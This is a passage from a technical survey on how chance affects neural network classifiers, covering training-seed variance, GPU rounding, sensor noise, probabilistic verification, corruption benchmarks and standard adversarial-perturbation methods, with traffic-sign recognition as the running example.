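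Instability requires more than one layer. Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-weight experiment with linear models, which have no hidden layers, and not one test prediction changed. The loss of such a model has a single minimum level, and runs that started with almost the same weights stayed close to each other. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy from zero to 0.28 percentage points. Training also remains sensitive after its early epochs. When Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let one source of randomness vary, the final variation was nearly as large as when it varied from the start.

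The effect is weaker in some settings. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, changing one weight gave a churn of 0.30%, compared with 0.56% for all sources. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-weight result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Jordan also lists two earlier studies that found initial weights matter more than data order, and one that found the opposite.

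### The share due to arithmetic

Morin and Willetts tried to measure the graphics processor's contribution directly. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points with fixed seeds and 2.7 with varied seeds. They concluded that processor arithmetic dominates the other sources of randomness, because the first figure is 74% of the second.

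That comparison overstates the effect of arithmetic. The variances of independent sources add, and 0.74 squared is about 0.55, so arithmetic accounts for about 55% of the variance. Jahn and Siebert mistakenly cited the result as 74% of the overall variance. Even the 55% figure is imprecise, because each group had only 50 runs. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 96%. The seeds may also cause more than the other 45%, because the sources overlap, and on their own the seeds might produce as much variation as the arithmetic did.

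In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) got a very different result with networks that generate images. The FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far a large set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, and lower is better. Across 25 networks trained with different seeds, the average FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.438. They then trained 24 networks with the same seeds, so that only the arithmetic could differ. The standard deviation fell to 0.047, which means the variance was about 1% of what it had been with different seeds.

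The sources also contributed unequally in that study. Varying only the random noise that this kind of training adds at each step gave a standard deviation of 0.336, compared with 0.294 for initial weights alone and 0.221 for data order alone. If their effects were independent, they would combine to 0.50, somewhat more than the measured 0.438, so the sources overlapped much less than in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

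The rounding differences grew in the same-seed runs. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, yet the score hardly changed. This cannot be fully explained by the fact that a score for a whole set of images can hide changes in individual ones. Accuracy is also an average over many images, and in Summers and Dinneen's runs it varied as much from arithmetic as from new initial weights. The two studies used different networks, tasks and training methods. Together they show that arithmetic can matter as much as the seed in one design and hardly at all in another, so a manufacturer would have to run the same-seed control on its own classifier.

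### New data and new seeds

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, varied the training set, which all the experiments above kept fixed. They used nine data sets from chemistry and materials science, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a molecule can enter the brain. For each data set they trained ten small networks on different bootstrap samples and compared all 45 pairs. Two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases.

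They then tested two ways of reducing churn. Averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap sample with different seeds changed churn by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine data sets and cut it from 21.8% to 17.2% on the ninth. Averaging five networks trained on different bootstrap samples cut churn by 40% to 54% on every data set. If seeds had caused most of the disagreement, averaging over seeds should have removed much of it. In Huang and colleagues' formula, data variance was the larger part.

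The benefit of averaging over samples may be smaller when a manufacturer collects new data. Each bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the examples, but five together omit less than 1%. Two groups of five networks therefore learned from nearly the same examples, which would make their averages agree more than if each group had used newly collected data. This doesn't affect the finding that averaging over seeds achieved little.

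The data sets were also small, with between 304 and 4,658 training examples, and the main experiments did not use images. Summers and Dinneen, using 50,000 images, found that changing the seed alone produced a churn of over 10%. The seed can therefore matter for a traffic-sign classifier, but an engineer who varies only the seed will probably underestimate how much the network depends on chance.

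In the three most unbalanced data sets, churn was two to four times as high for the less common answer as for the more common one. In the data set on molecules entering the brain, it was 18.0% for the rarer answer and 5.2% for the other. A network's answers for a sign that appears only a few times in the training images might similarly depend on which photographs the engineers happened to collect. However, low churn does not prove accuracy, because two copies can give the same wrong answer.

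### Whether the variation matters

Jordan argues that variation between runs is mostly harmless for standard training. He trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. At the longest, 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. This gap might tempt a manufacturer to train many copies and install the one with the highest score.

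Jordan tested this by splitting the 10,000 test images into halves. The best quarter of the networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Most of the apparent advantage came from the particular images in the test.

The errors behaved almost like independent coin tosses. For example, 36.2% of the networks correctly classified one difficult image and 60.7% correctly classified another. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that misclassify image i, and n the number of test images. Independent errors would produce a variance in test accuracy of

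(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. Subtracting the calculated variance from the measured variance gives an estimate of how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan puts the standard deviation of this remaining variation at 0.033 points.

For a task with two classes, Jordan also derives a way to predict the variation without retraining. Suppose that a share q of the trained copies call an image a stop sign, and that a share q of all such images really are stop signs. A randomly chosen copy is wrong about such an image with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of its error is q(1 − q), half as much. Averaged over a whole test set, this gives

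variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2n).

For an error rate of 5% on 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points. Its predictions closely matched the measured values across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. An engineer can use it to judge whether a difference between two designs is larger than retraining alone would produce.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial defects and on ObjectNet, a collection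 of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |

By Jordan's formula, independent errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.22 percentage points, whatever the accuracy. The spread under pixelation is ten times this limit, so some copies really are better than others at recognising pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues found that ordinary test scores correlated only weakly with results on damaged images, so those scores did not identify the better copies. Correlations between one kind of damage and another were also weak.

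Training on more data did not solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues tested 30 copies of a larger network that was first trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images. Average accuracy was higher on every test, but the standard deviation across copies was still 0.8 points under pixelation and 1.9 points under altered contrast. They also compared two copies of a network that diagnoses eye disease. The copies' probabilities were about equally reliable on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly differed in reliability on images from a fifth type. A car manufacturer that changes its camera supplier could face a similar problem.

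The measurements are consistent. On ordinary ImageNet images, D'Amour and colleagues found no more variation than randomly distributed errors would produce, as Jordan's account predicts. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found that genuine differences between them grew when the test images were unlike the training images. The estimated standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the main test set and 0.257 on a set of sketches. He calls this an exception to his conclusion and says the reason is unknown. His other exception is unstable training, as when he adapted the large language model BERT-Large to a new task and the genuine standard deviation between runs was 2.08 points.

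The dispute is therefore about which test resembles actual use. Jordan's conclusion applies to a sign classifier if the mix of images on the road matches the test set, but not to weather or cameras that the training set lacked. However, the largest differences in D'Amour and colleagues' study came from severe artificial damage to the images. On the more natural ObjectNet images, the standard deviation was about twice that on comparable ImageNet images for the 50-layer ResNet and about five times for the larger network. Real driving conditions could fall anywhere in this range.

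Copies with similar average accuracy can also differ on individual images. In Jordan's experiment, the copies were almost equally accurate overall, but about a third of them correctly classified the first difficult image and the rest did not. If that image were a road sign and every car in a fleet used the same copy, the cars would either all classify it correctly or all get it wrong. D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images.

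A manufacturer with several copies should therefore compare them on rain, darkness and other conditions it expects, since one ordinary test score cannot separate them. It should also confirm its choice on new images, because the copy that scores best on a small rain test may have done so by luck, like the winners in Jordan's split test.

### What fixing the seed achieves

Fixing the seed makes the random draws repeatable, which helps engineers find faults and change one thing at a time. It doesn't guarantee an identical network, as Morin and Willetts' fixed-seed runs show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a typical program that sets the seeds of several software libraries and selects repeatable operations on the graphics processor. According to a comment in the program, this last setting can slow training and may not cover every operation. Jahn and Siebert report, however, that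 newer tools let them train repeatably on graphics processors.

Even if training were perfectly repeatable, the manufacturer would still be uncertain about which copy it has. A fixed seed selects one of the many networks that the procedure could have produced, but it does not show whether that network is typical. The seed can also matter for security. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that it strongly affects how well networks provably resist small changes to their inputs. Dufour and colleagues recommend reporting results over several training seeds. Combining several copies can reduce the variation itself.

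A fixed seed also gives little protection when the data change. If engineers add one photograph and retrain, the batches change, and the instability that Summers and Dinneen measured could make the new network very different from the old one. The new network might read the sign in the added photograph correctly but misread others that the old one got right, so engineers need to compare the two networks' answers image by image as well as checking average accuracy.

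### Tampering with training

Poisoning attacks exploit the same training inputs that chance affects. An attacker can add images or change labels, and may also be able to influence the weights just by controlling the order of the images. Tampering pushes the network towards a result the attacker wants, whereas rounding errors change it unpredictably. Retraining with new seeds may not help, because every copy learns from the same corrupted data. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by controlling who can change the data and the training program, and by keeping records to check both.

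## Random noise at run time

The noise ν still differs in every frame after a manufacturer has installed a trained copy of the classifier in its cars. A parked car that photographs the same stop sign a thousand times gets a thousand slightly different images. Engineers can measure some of this variation well enough to estimate how often it will change the classifier's answer. No one has measured a distribution for other changes, such as a scratch across the lens.

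### From the lens to the network

Photons reach each pixel of an image sensor at random moments, so the number that arrive during one exposure varies even when the scene stays the same. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while a dark one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. The sensor's electronics then add read-out noise, which is about the same in light and darkness. If the read-out noise is equivalent to 5 photons, a pixel that collects 4 photons on average has a total noise of √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.4, which is more than the signal.

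Motion blur spreads the light from one point of the sign over several pixels. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 30 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. Rain and fog scatter light before it reaches the lens. Vibration and temperature slowly shift the camera's aim, focus and colour response, which is called calibration drift. Like a dirty lens, drift affects every frame in almost the same way, so voting over frames does not remove the errors it causes.

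Compression also changes the image. The JPEG format discards fine detail to save space, and different software can reconstruct slightly different pixels from the same file. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes a test in which five phone models ran the same classifier on the same stored photographs. With JPEG files, 0.64% of the predictions were unstable, compared with none for PNG files, which preserve every pixel exactly. The phones' processors therefore had no visible effect on the predictions, and the instability probably came from differences in how the operating systems decoded the JPEG files.

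The last source of noise in the chain is rounding inside the network. It is usually thousands of times smaller than photon noise, but it can cause the network to give identical images different scores.

### Known noise and unmodelled conditions

Photon noise has a distribution known from physics, and its size on a particular camera can be measured from photographs of a grey card. Weather is harder to describe with a distribution. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a driving model on 1,996 real driving sequences with artificial camera defects. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 for a typical sensor and 50 for heavy noise, and it multiplies brightness by 0.4 to imitate dusk or a tunnel entrance and by 1.6 to imitate sun glare. These settings define how severe each condition is, but not how often a car encounters it.

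An overall failure rate needs both. Suppose that a classifier misreads 0.1% of signs in ordinary conditions, which make up 95% of driving, and 4% under heavy noise, which makes up the other 5%. Its overall failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%.

Suppose the engineers overlooked low sun on a wet road, which makes up 1% of driving and causes the classifier to misread half of all signs. The true error rate is then about 0.8%. More samples from the original two conditions would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but would not expose the missing condition.

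Rounding errors do not always form the bell curve that engineers commonly assume. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* by repeatedly adding up lists of a million numbers on graphics processors. The errors approached a bell curve with one method of addition, but not with another, in which each parallel unit added its number directly to a shared total. They could not explain the second distribution because the way NVIDIA's processors schedule work is proprietary.

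### The probabilistic verification problem

Let X = x + ν be a noisy image with a stated distribution, and let C be the set of safe outputs. For a photograph of a stop sign, C contains every list of scores in which "stop" has the highest score. The probabilistic verification problem is to decide whether

Pr[f(X; θ) ∈ C] ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the failure rate that the engineers are willing to accept.

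The calculation would be easy if the network only multiplied its inputs by weights and added them, because Gaussian noise, which has a bell-shaped distribution, would remain Gaussian. But most networks also apply a nonlinear function after each layer. The common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so if the values follow a bell curve centred on zero, half of them become zero and the rest stay positive. The next layer combines many such mixtures, and the exact distribution soon becomes too complicated to compute. Engineers therefore either calculate a bound on the probability or estimate it from samples.

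In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) calculate a lower bound on the probability that the output is safe. They start with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of all inputs, that contains the noisy image with probability at least p. They then describe each ReLU, y = max(0, x), by the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. Weighted sums of these conditions are easier to handle than the function itself, but they allow some outputs that the network cannot produce. The researchers use semidefinite programming, a method of optimising over matrices, to find a second ellipsoid that contains all the allowed outputs. If this second ellipsoid lies inside C, the output is safe with probability at least p.

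The bound uses only the average and the covariance of the noise (how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together), so it gives a larger ellipsoid than it would if the noise distribution were known. For an image with 3,072 values, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the 99% ellipsoid is a ball. Its radius is about 57σ if the noise is known to be Gaussian, but σ√(3,072 / 0.01) ≈ 554σ if only the average and covariance are known.

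Even the test with the smaller ball can be far too strict. In a linear classifier, only noise along one direction changes the gap between the two highest scores, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σ. For 99% safety, the image needs to lie only 2.3σ from the boundary between the two classes. The ball test requires 57σ because the ball includes images in which all the noise pushes in the worst direction, which almost never happens by chance. The method may therefore reject many safe networks, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

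Anderson and Sojoudi found a similar problem with PROVEN, an earlier method that encloses the network between two linear functions before it bounds the probability. On ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, their sampling method certified noise ranges about 7 to 44 times as wide for the same failure rate. The advantage was greatest for large, deep networks and much smaller for linear classifiers, where PROVEN's enclosure is exact. They also note that Fazlyab and colleagues demonstrated semidefinite programming only on small, single-layer networks, so it may not scale to realistic ones.

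### No failures in 3,000 trials

Sampling needs no knowledge of the network's interior. An engineer draws noisy images from the distribution, runs the network on each one and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − q)ᴺ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A network with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would complete 3,000 trials without a failure at most about 5% of the time. If there are no failures, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. After N trials without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, whatever the size of the network. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

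A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%. The engineer cannot discard that run and repeat the test until a run has no failures, because even a bad network would eventually pass. A good network can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the allowed rate, it will have at least one failure in about 26% of such tests.

The result holds only for the distribution the engineer sampled. If all 3,000 images are noisy copies of one photograph, the limit applies to that photograph and not to stop signs in general. The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 frames come from 100 approaches to signs, and the frames within each approach always succeed or fail together, they count as only 100 trials and the limit is about 3%. The test also does not measure performance on the worst input, which an attacker can search for.

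Published methods often require more samples than this simple count. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that a network passes if no sample fails and

N ≥ (2/Δ)(ln(1/β) + 1),

where β is the accepted risk of a false certificate. For Δ = 0.1% and β = 5%, this gives 7,992 samples, compared with 2,995 for the simple count. Their method also reports the smallest gap between the correct class and a competing class in any sample, which shows how close the network came to failing.

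### SAVER and the choice of method

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a free toolbox with two sampling methods. Both use the signed distance from each output to the boundary of the safe set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. If a network fails the test, this distance shows how much larger the safe set would have to be for the network to pass.

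The toolbox's scenario method relies on the most extreme sample, and its sample bound resembles Anderson and Sojoudi's. Its other method uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality to estimate the whole distribution of distances to within a tolerance t. It needs

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2t²)

samples, so halving the tolerance quadruples the work. In one example, the toolbox checked whether a classifier would still recognise a handwritten 7 in 99% of cases after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 was added to each pixel. At 99.9% confidence, the scenario method needed 1,251 samples and the DKW method needed 38,005 for a tolerance of one percentage point. The classifier failed the test.

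| Method | What engineers need | What a pass guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite programming | All weights, and the average and covariance of the noise | Safe with probability at least p, with no sampling error | Rejects many safe networks; hard to scale |
| Scenario sampling | Independent samples of the noise | Failure rate at most Δ, with confidence 1 − β | One failure prevents a certificate |
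| DKW sampling | Independent samples of the noise | Share of safe outputs known to within t, with confidence 1 − β | Needs many more samples for a small t |

The toolbox can also test a whole control system. In a simulation, a neural network used images from a camera on a light aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's position on a runway, and a controller used those estimates to steer. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline. With noise in every image, it had to be within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres in at least 90% of runs. The 381 simulations took two hours, and the system failed. The toolbox calculated that, for the system to pass, the limit would have to be 1.9 metres with the DKW method or 2.25 metres with the scenario method.

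In the simulation, 90% of runs stayed within 1.9 metres, but the test had a tolerance of ten percentage points, so the true share could be as low as 80%. The scenario method's larger figure does support the 90% claim.

Engineers may want to know the likely range of a network's output, such as a steering angle, as well as whether the output is safe. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) solves both problems in one optimisation. Estimating the range first and then checking its safety can fail to show that a safe network is safe, because a simple shape used to represent the range, such as a ball, may include unsafe outputs that the network never produces.

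### Corruption benchmarks

Benchmarks test networks on a fixed list of artificial defects, which avoids the need for a distribution. The best-known, ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes two successors. ImageNet-C-bar adds 10 types, and ImageNet-3DCC adds 12 that use the scene's three-dimensional shape to imitate real distortions.

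*Later Is Better* (October 2026) reports results for two small image classifiers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, in versions that process fewer pieces of each image to save computation. The table shows their accuracy at the highest severity.

| Test | DeiT-S | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C-bar, average | 50.3% | 47.3% |
| Blue noise (fine-grained) | 50.4% | 53.1% |
| Brownish noise (coarse) | 66.4% | 60.4% |
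| ImageNet-3DCC, average | 42.2% | 41.5% |
| Bit errors | 15.5% | 16.7% |

DeiT-S is better on average but worse under blue noise, so the better choice depends on the noise the camera produces. Larger networks would probably have higher scores. Some errors at this severity may be unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. It found that Gaussian noise from level 3 upwards visibly reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text.

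Researchers often summarise such results as the mean corruption error. For each type of corruption, they divide the model's total error by that of a reference model, then average the ratios. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies this measure to models that answer questions about images, using 49 types of corruption. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best result on one set of questions, MMBench, with errors averaging 62.9% of the reference model's. If the reference model gets 40% of the answers wrong, this ratio corresponds to an error rate of about 25%. A model that is more accurate on clean images also tends to get a lower ratio, even if corruption harms it just as much.

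The average gives every corruption the same weight, but a car in Arizona encounters dust more often than snow. Most tests also apply one corruption at a time, although rain at night causes darkness, glare and blur together. The choice of images can affect the failure rate too. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that deliberately keeps questions for which corruption changes the model's answer. This makes it useful for studying failures, but its failure rate would overstate how often they occur on ordinary images.

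Driving benchmarks address some of these problems. *DRIVE-C* (2026) adds controlled defects to real video from forward-facing car cameras. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) uses weather tests that simultaneously affect the camera and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Simulated fog blurs the image and removes distant lidar points. A test that damaged only one sensor would make the other look like a more reliable backup than it is.

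If noise makes a car steer slightly to the left, its next image will differ from the recorded one, so a fixed set of recordings cannot show how errors build up as the car drives. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore tests the same camera and lidar defects on recorded data, on the car's hardware connected to a simulator, and in a real moving vehicle.

### Different outputs from identical inputs

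Both during training and when a finished network computes an answer, the timing of a graphics processor's parallel units can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. The order can also change with the number of inputs processed together, because the software divides up the work differently.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues studied the timing effect in both training and inference (using a trained network to compute answers). Their network sorted 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects, using each paper's text and the citations between papers. They trained 1,000 copies under each of four conditions and compared the outputs with those of a fully repeatable version.

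| Training | Inference | Average relative difference | Share of output values that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Repeatable | 0 | 0 |
| Repeatable | Variable | 2.6 millionths | 12% |
| Variable | Repeatable | 4.3 millionths | 16% |
| Variable | Variable | 5.1 millionths | 21% |

Variable training had the larger effect, but variable inference also mattered. The two combined almost as independent errors would, since √(2.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.0. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, by contrast, the effects of different sources overlapped almost completely. Training lasted only ten epochs in this experiment, so the differences may not have had time to grow. The experiment measured changes in the output values, not in the chosen subjects, so it does not show whether any answer changed. On the graphics processor, repeatable inference took 3.9 milliseconds and variable inference took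 2.2. Repeatable inference was much faster on a Groq chip, though some of the researchers worked for a Groq company.

Many networks use no operations whose result depends on timing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a language model gave exactly the same internal values in ten repeated runs on each of seven graphics processors, as long as the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) stayed the same. Values differed between processors with different architectures. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), however, one image-processing operation gave three different outputs over 10,000 identical runs on an AMD processor, but was repeatable on NVIDIA hardware.

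Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from 2025, traces most of the variation in language-model services to batch size. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. The researchers sent one question 1,000 times to a model set to choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers used operations that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

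The same effect could occur in a car. If the software processes all the signs in a frame as one batch, the scores for a stop sign may depend slightly on how many other signs are in view. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication at twelve batch sizes. At eleven of them, the result for one input differed from the result when that input was processed alone. A manufacturer could avoid this by always using the same batch size and filling empty places with blank images.

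Making results independent of batch size slows down a busy server. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that output fell by 56% when one request that needed repeatable results forced the whole batch to use slower operations.

### When rounding changes a decision

A tiny difference in the scores changes the answer only if the two highest scores are almost equal. If rounding moves each score by at most r, the answer cannot change when the gap between the two highest scores is more than 2r. For example, if r is 0.00001 and the gaps for different images are spread evenly between 0 and 10, rounding could change the answer for at most two images in a million.

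Some systems amplify small differences. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so if noise changes which of two nearly tied words is selected, the rest of the answer can change too. If a car brakes only when a probability exceeds a threshold, a tiny change near that threshold can determine whether it brakes, and everything its camera records afterwards will differ.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, report much higher rates of disagreement, but for images altered to cause it. A program searched for small changes to each medical image that kept a model's answer correct on one graphics processor and made it wrong when the model ran on several. The search found disagreements for 21% to 98% of the images, depending on the model and software. These rates show that such images are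 often easy to construct, but they don't show that patients' unaltered scans often cause disagreements.

For a sign classifier in normal use, rounding adds little to the effect of sensor noise. If a sign's two highest scores are close enough for rounding to change the answer, the answer will probably vary between successive frames anyway, because photon noise moves the scores much further than rounding does. Rounding matters more when engineers investigate an accident. If they rerun a stored frame on a computer with a different processor, the answer may differ from the one computed in the car, so they need the original hardware and software or a record of the car's scores.

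## How adversarial perturbations are found

An attacker can search for a perturbation that changes a sign classifier's output, usually by following the gradient of the loss. Engineers use the same search methods to test a network before they deploy it.

### Why tolerance of noise does not help

The earlier comparison of an attacker with random noise (3,072 units of loss against about 55) treated every pixel value as equally important. A linear score, w·x, allows for differences. It multiplies each of the n pixel values by its own weight and adds the results. Let the score be the gap between the correct class and its closest competitor, so that the answer changes when the gap falls below zero. An attacker who can change every value by ε lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change then reduces the gap, by a total of

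ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. If chance picks the signs, the gap typically moves by

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm. When all the weights are equal, the first result is √n times the second. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388.

The ratio is lower when the weights are unequal. If the score depends equally on only 100 of the values, the ratio is 10. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.8√n, or 310 for the same image. When the L2 size of the change is fixed instead, a random change typically moves the gap 1/√n as far as the worst change of the same size, whatever the weights are.

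Although deep networks are not linear, the boundary between two classes may be nearly flat close to a given image, and the same reasoning then applies. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear and quadratic classifiers tolerate noise and attack to different degrees. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the √n ratio to more general classifiers. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, covered further kinds of noise, including rounding and noise that affects only a few pixels. They report that their formulas accurately predicted how much noise deep image classifiers could tolerate.

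In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared attacks and noise image by image. For the German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, they trained a separate small network to tell each pair of classes apart. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. Their attack computed the gradient once, moved the image along it in small steps and recorded the shortest distance at which the predicted class changed. They then applied 2,000 random changes to the image, each with an L2 size that was a fixed multiple of that distance. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if any of these changed the predicted class. The table gives results on test images. The first two columns show the median over several pairs of classes.

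| | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 2,700 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.8% |
| Correctly classified images that the attack changed | 77.0% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, changed by noise twice as large | 0.4% | 0.2% | Almost none |
| Changed by noise five times as large | 5.1% | 2.6% | Almost none |
| Changed by noise ten times as large | 36.1% | 40.6% | 2.5% |

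The last three rows overstate the danger from noise, because each image had 2,000 chances to fail. For one photograph of an aeroplane, only 4 of the 2,000 random changes at the largest size altered the network's answer, while an attack a tenth of that size altered it every time.

Sutton and colleagues also proved how rare such failures should be near a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance r and the noise comes from a ball of radius R around the image, the probability that one random change crosses it is at most

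½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

For a traffic-sign image and noise ten times as large as the attack, this probability is less than one in a million, so 2,000 attempts should succeed for at most about 0.13% of images, but the measured figure was 36%. Real boundaries curve, which could explain part of the difference, and the attack may have missed a closer point on the boundary. If the nearest boundary were about two-thirds as far away as the attack suggested, the flat model would produce roughly the measured rate. One result suggests such misses. For the pair of signs "end of no passing" and "keep right", noise of the same size as the attack changed the answer for 1.8% of the images, which would be almost impossible if the attack had found the nearest point on a flat boundary.

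The formula therefore correctly predicts that the contrast between noise and attack grows with image size, as the ImageNet column shows, but its numbers are unreliable for small images.

However, noise does reveal the weakness in one case, when many examples lie extremely close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues created this case by constructing two classes that touch. The small part of the noise that points towards the boundary is then enough to carry some examples across, regardless of the number of dimensions. When they put a fixed gap between the classes, the probability of noise carrying an example across fell towards zero as the dimension grew. Testing a classifier only with noise would therefore miss its weakness when there is such a gap.

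### Training with random noise

An obvious remedy is to add random noise to the training images. Sutton and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, drawing new noise each time the network processed an image. The table shows their test results, averaged over nine pairs of classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the strongest noise can turn a black pixel white.

| Largest noise per value in training | Accuracy | Correctly classified images that the attack changed | Average L2 size of a successful attack |
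|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

The strongest noise lowered average accuracy by nine percentage points but left the average share of vulnerable images unchanged. Its effect on that share varied widely between pairs, with a fall from 78% to 62% for ships and trucks and a rise from 86% to 99% for cars and birds. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be due to chance in training.

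Successful attacks had to be slightly larger after training with the strongest noise. Sutton and colleagues point out that this apparent benefit may be an artefact, because the test leaves out images that the network already misclassifies. A less accurate network misclassifies many of the images near the decision boundary, which are the easiest to attack, so those images are not tested. They conclude that removing adversarial examples takes more demanding training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

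### From one gradient to many

Szegedy and colleagues, who reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, treated the search as an optimisation problem. According to Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, they minimised the L2 distance from the original image while keeping the answer wrong. In symbols, the search looks for the δ that solves

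minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ; θ) = t,

where t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. They used L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that compares successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. It finds small perturbations but needs many calculations for each image.

The fast gradient sign method, published by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, needs only one gradient:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

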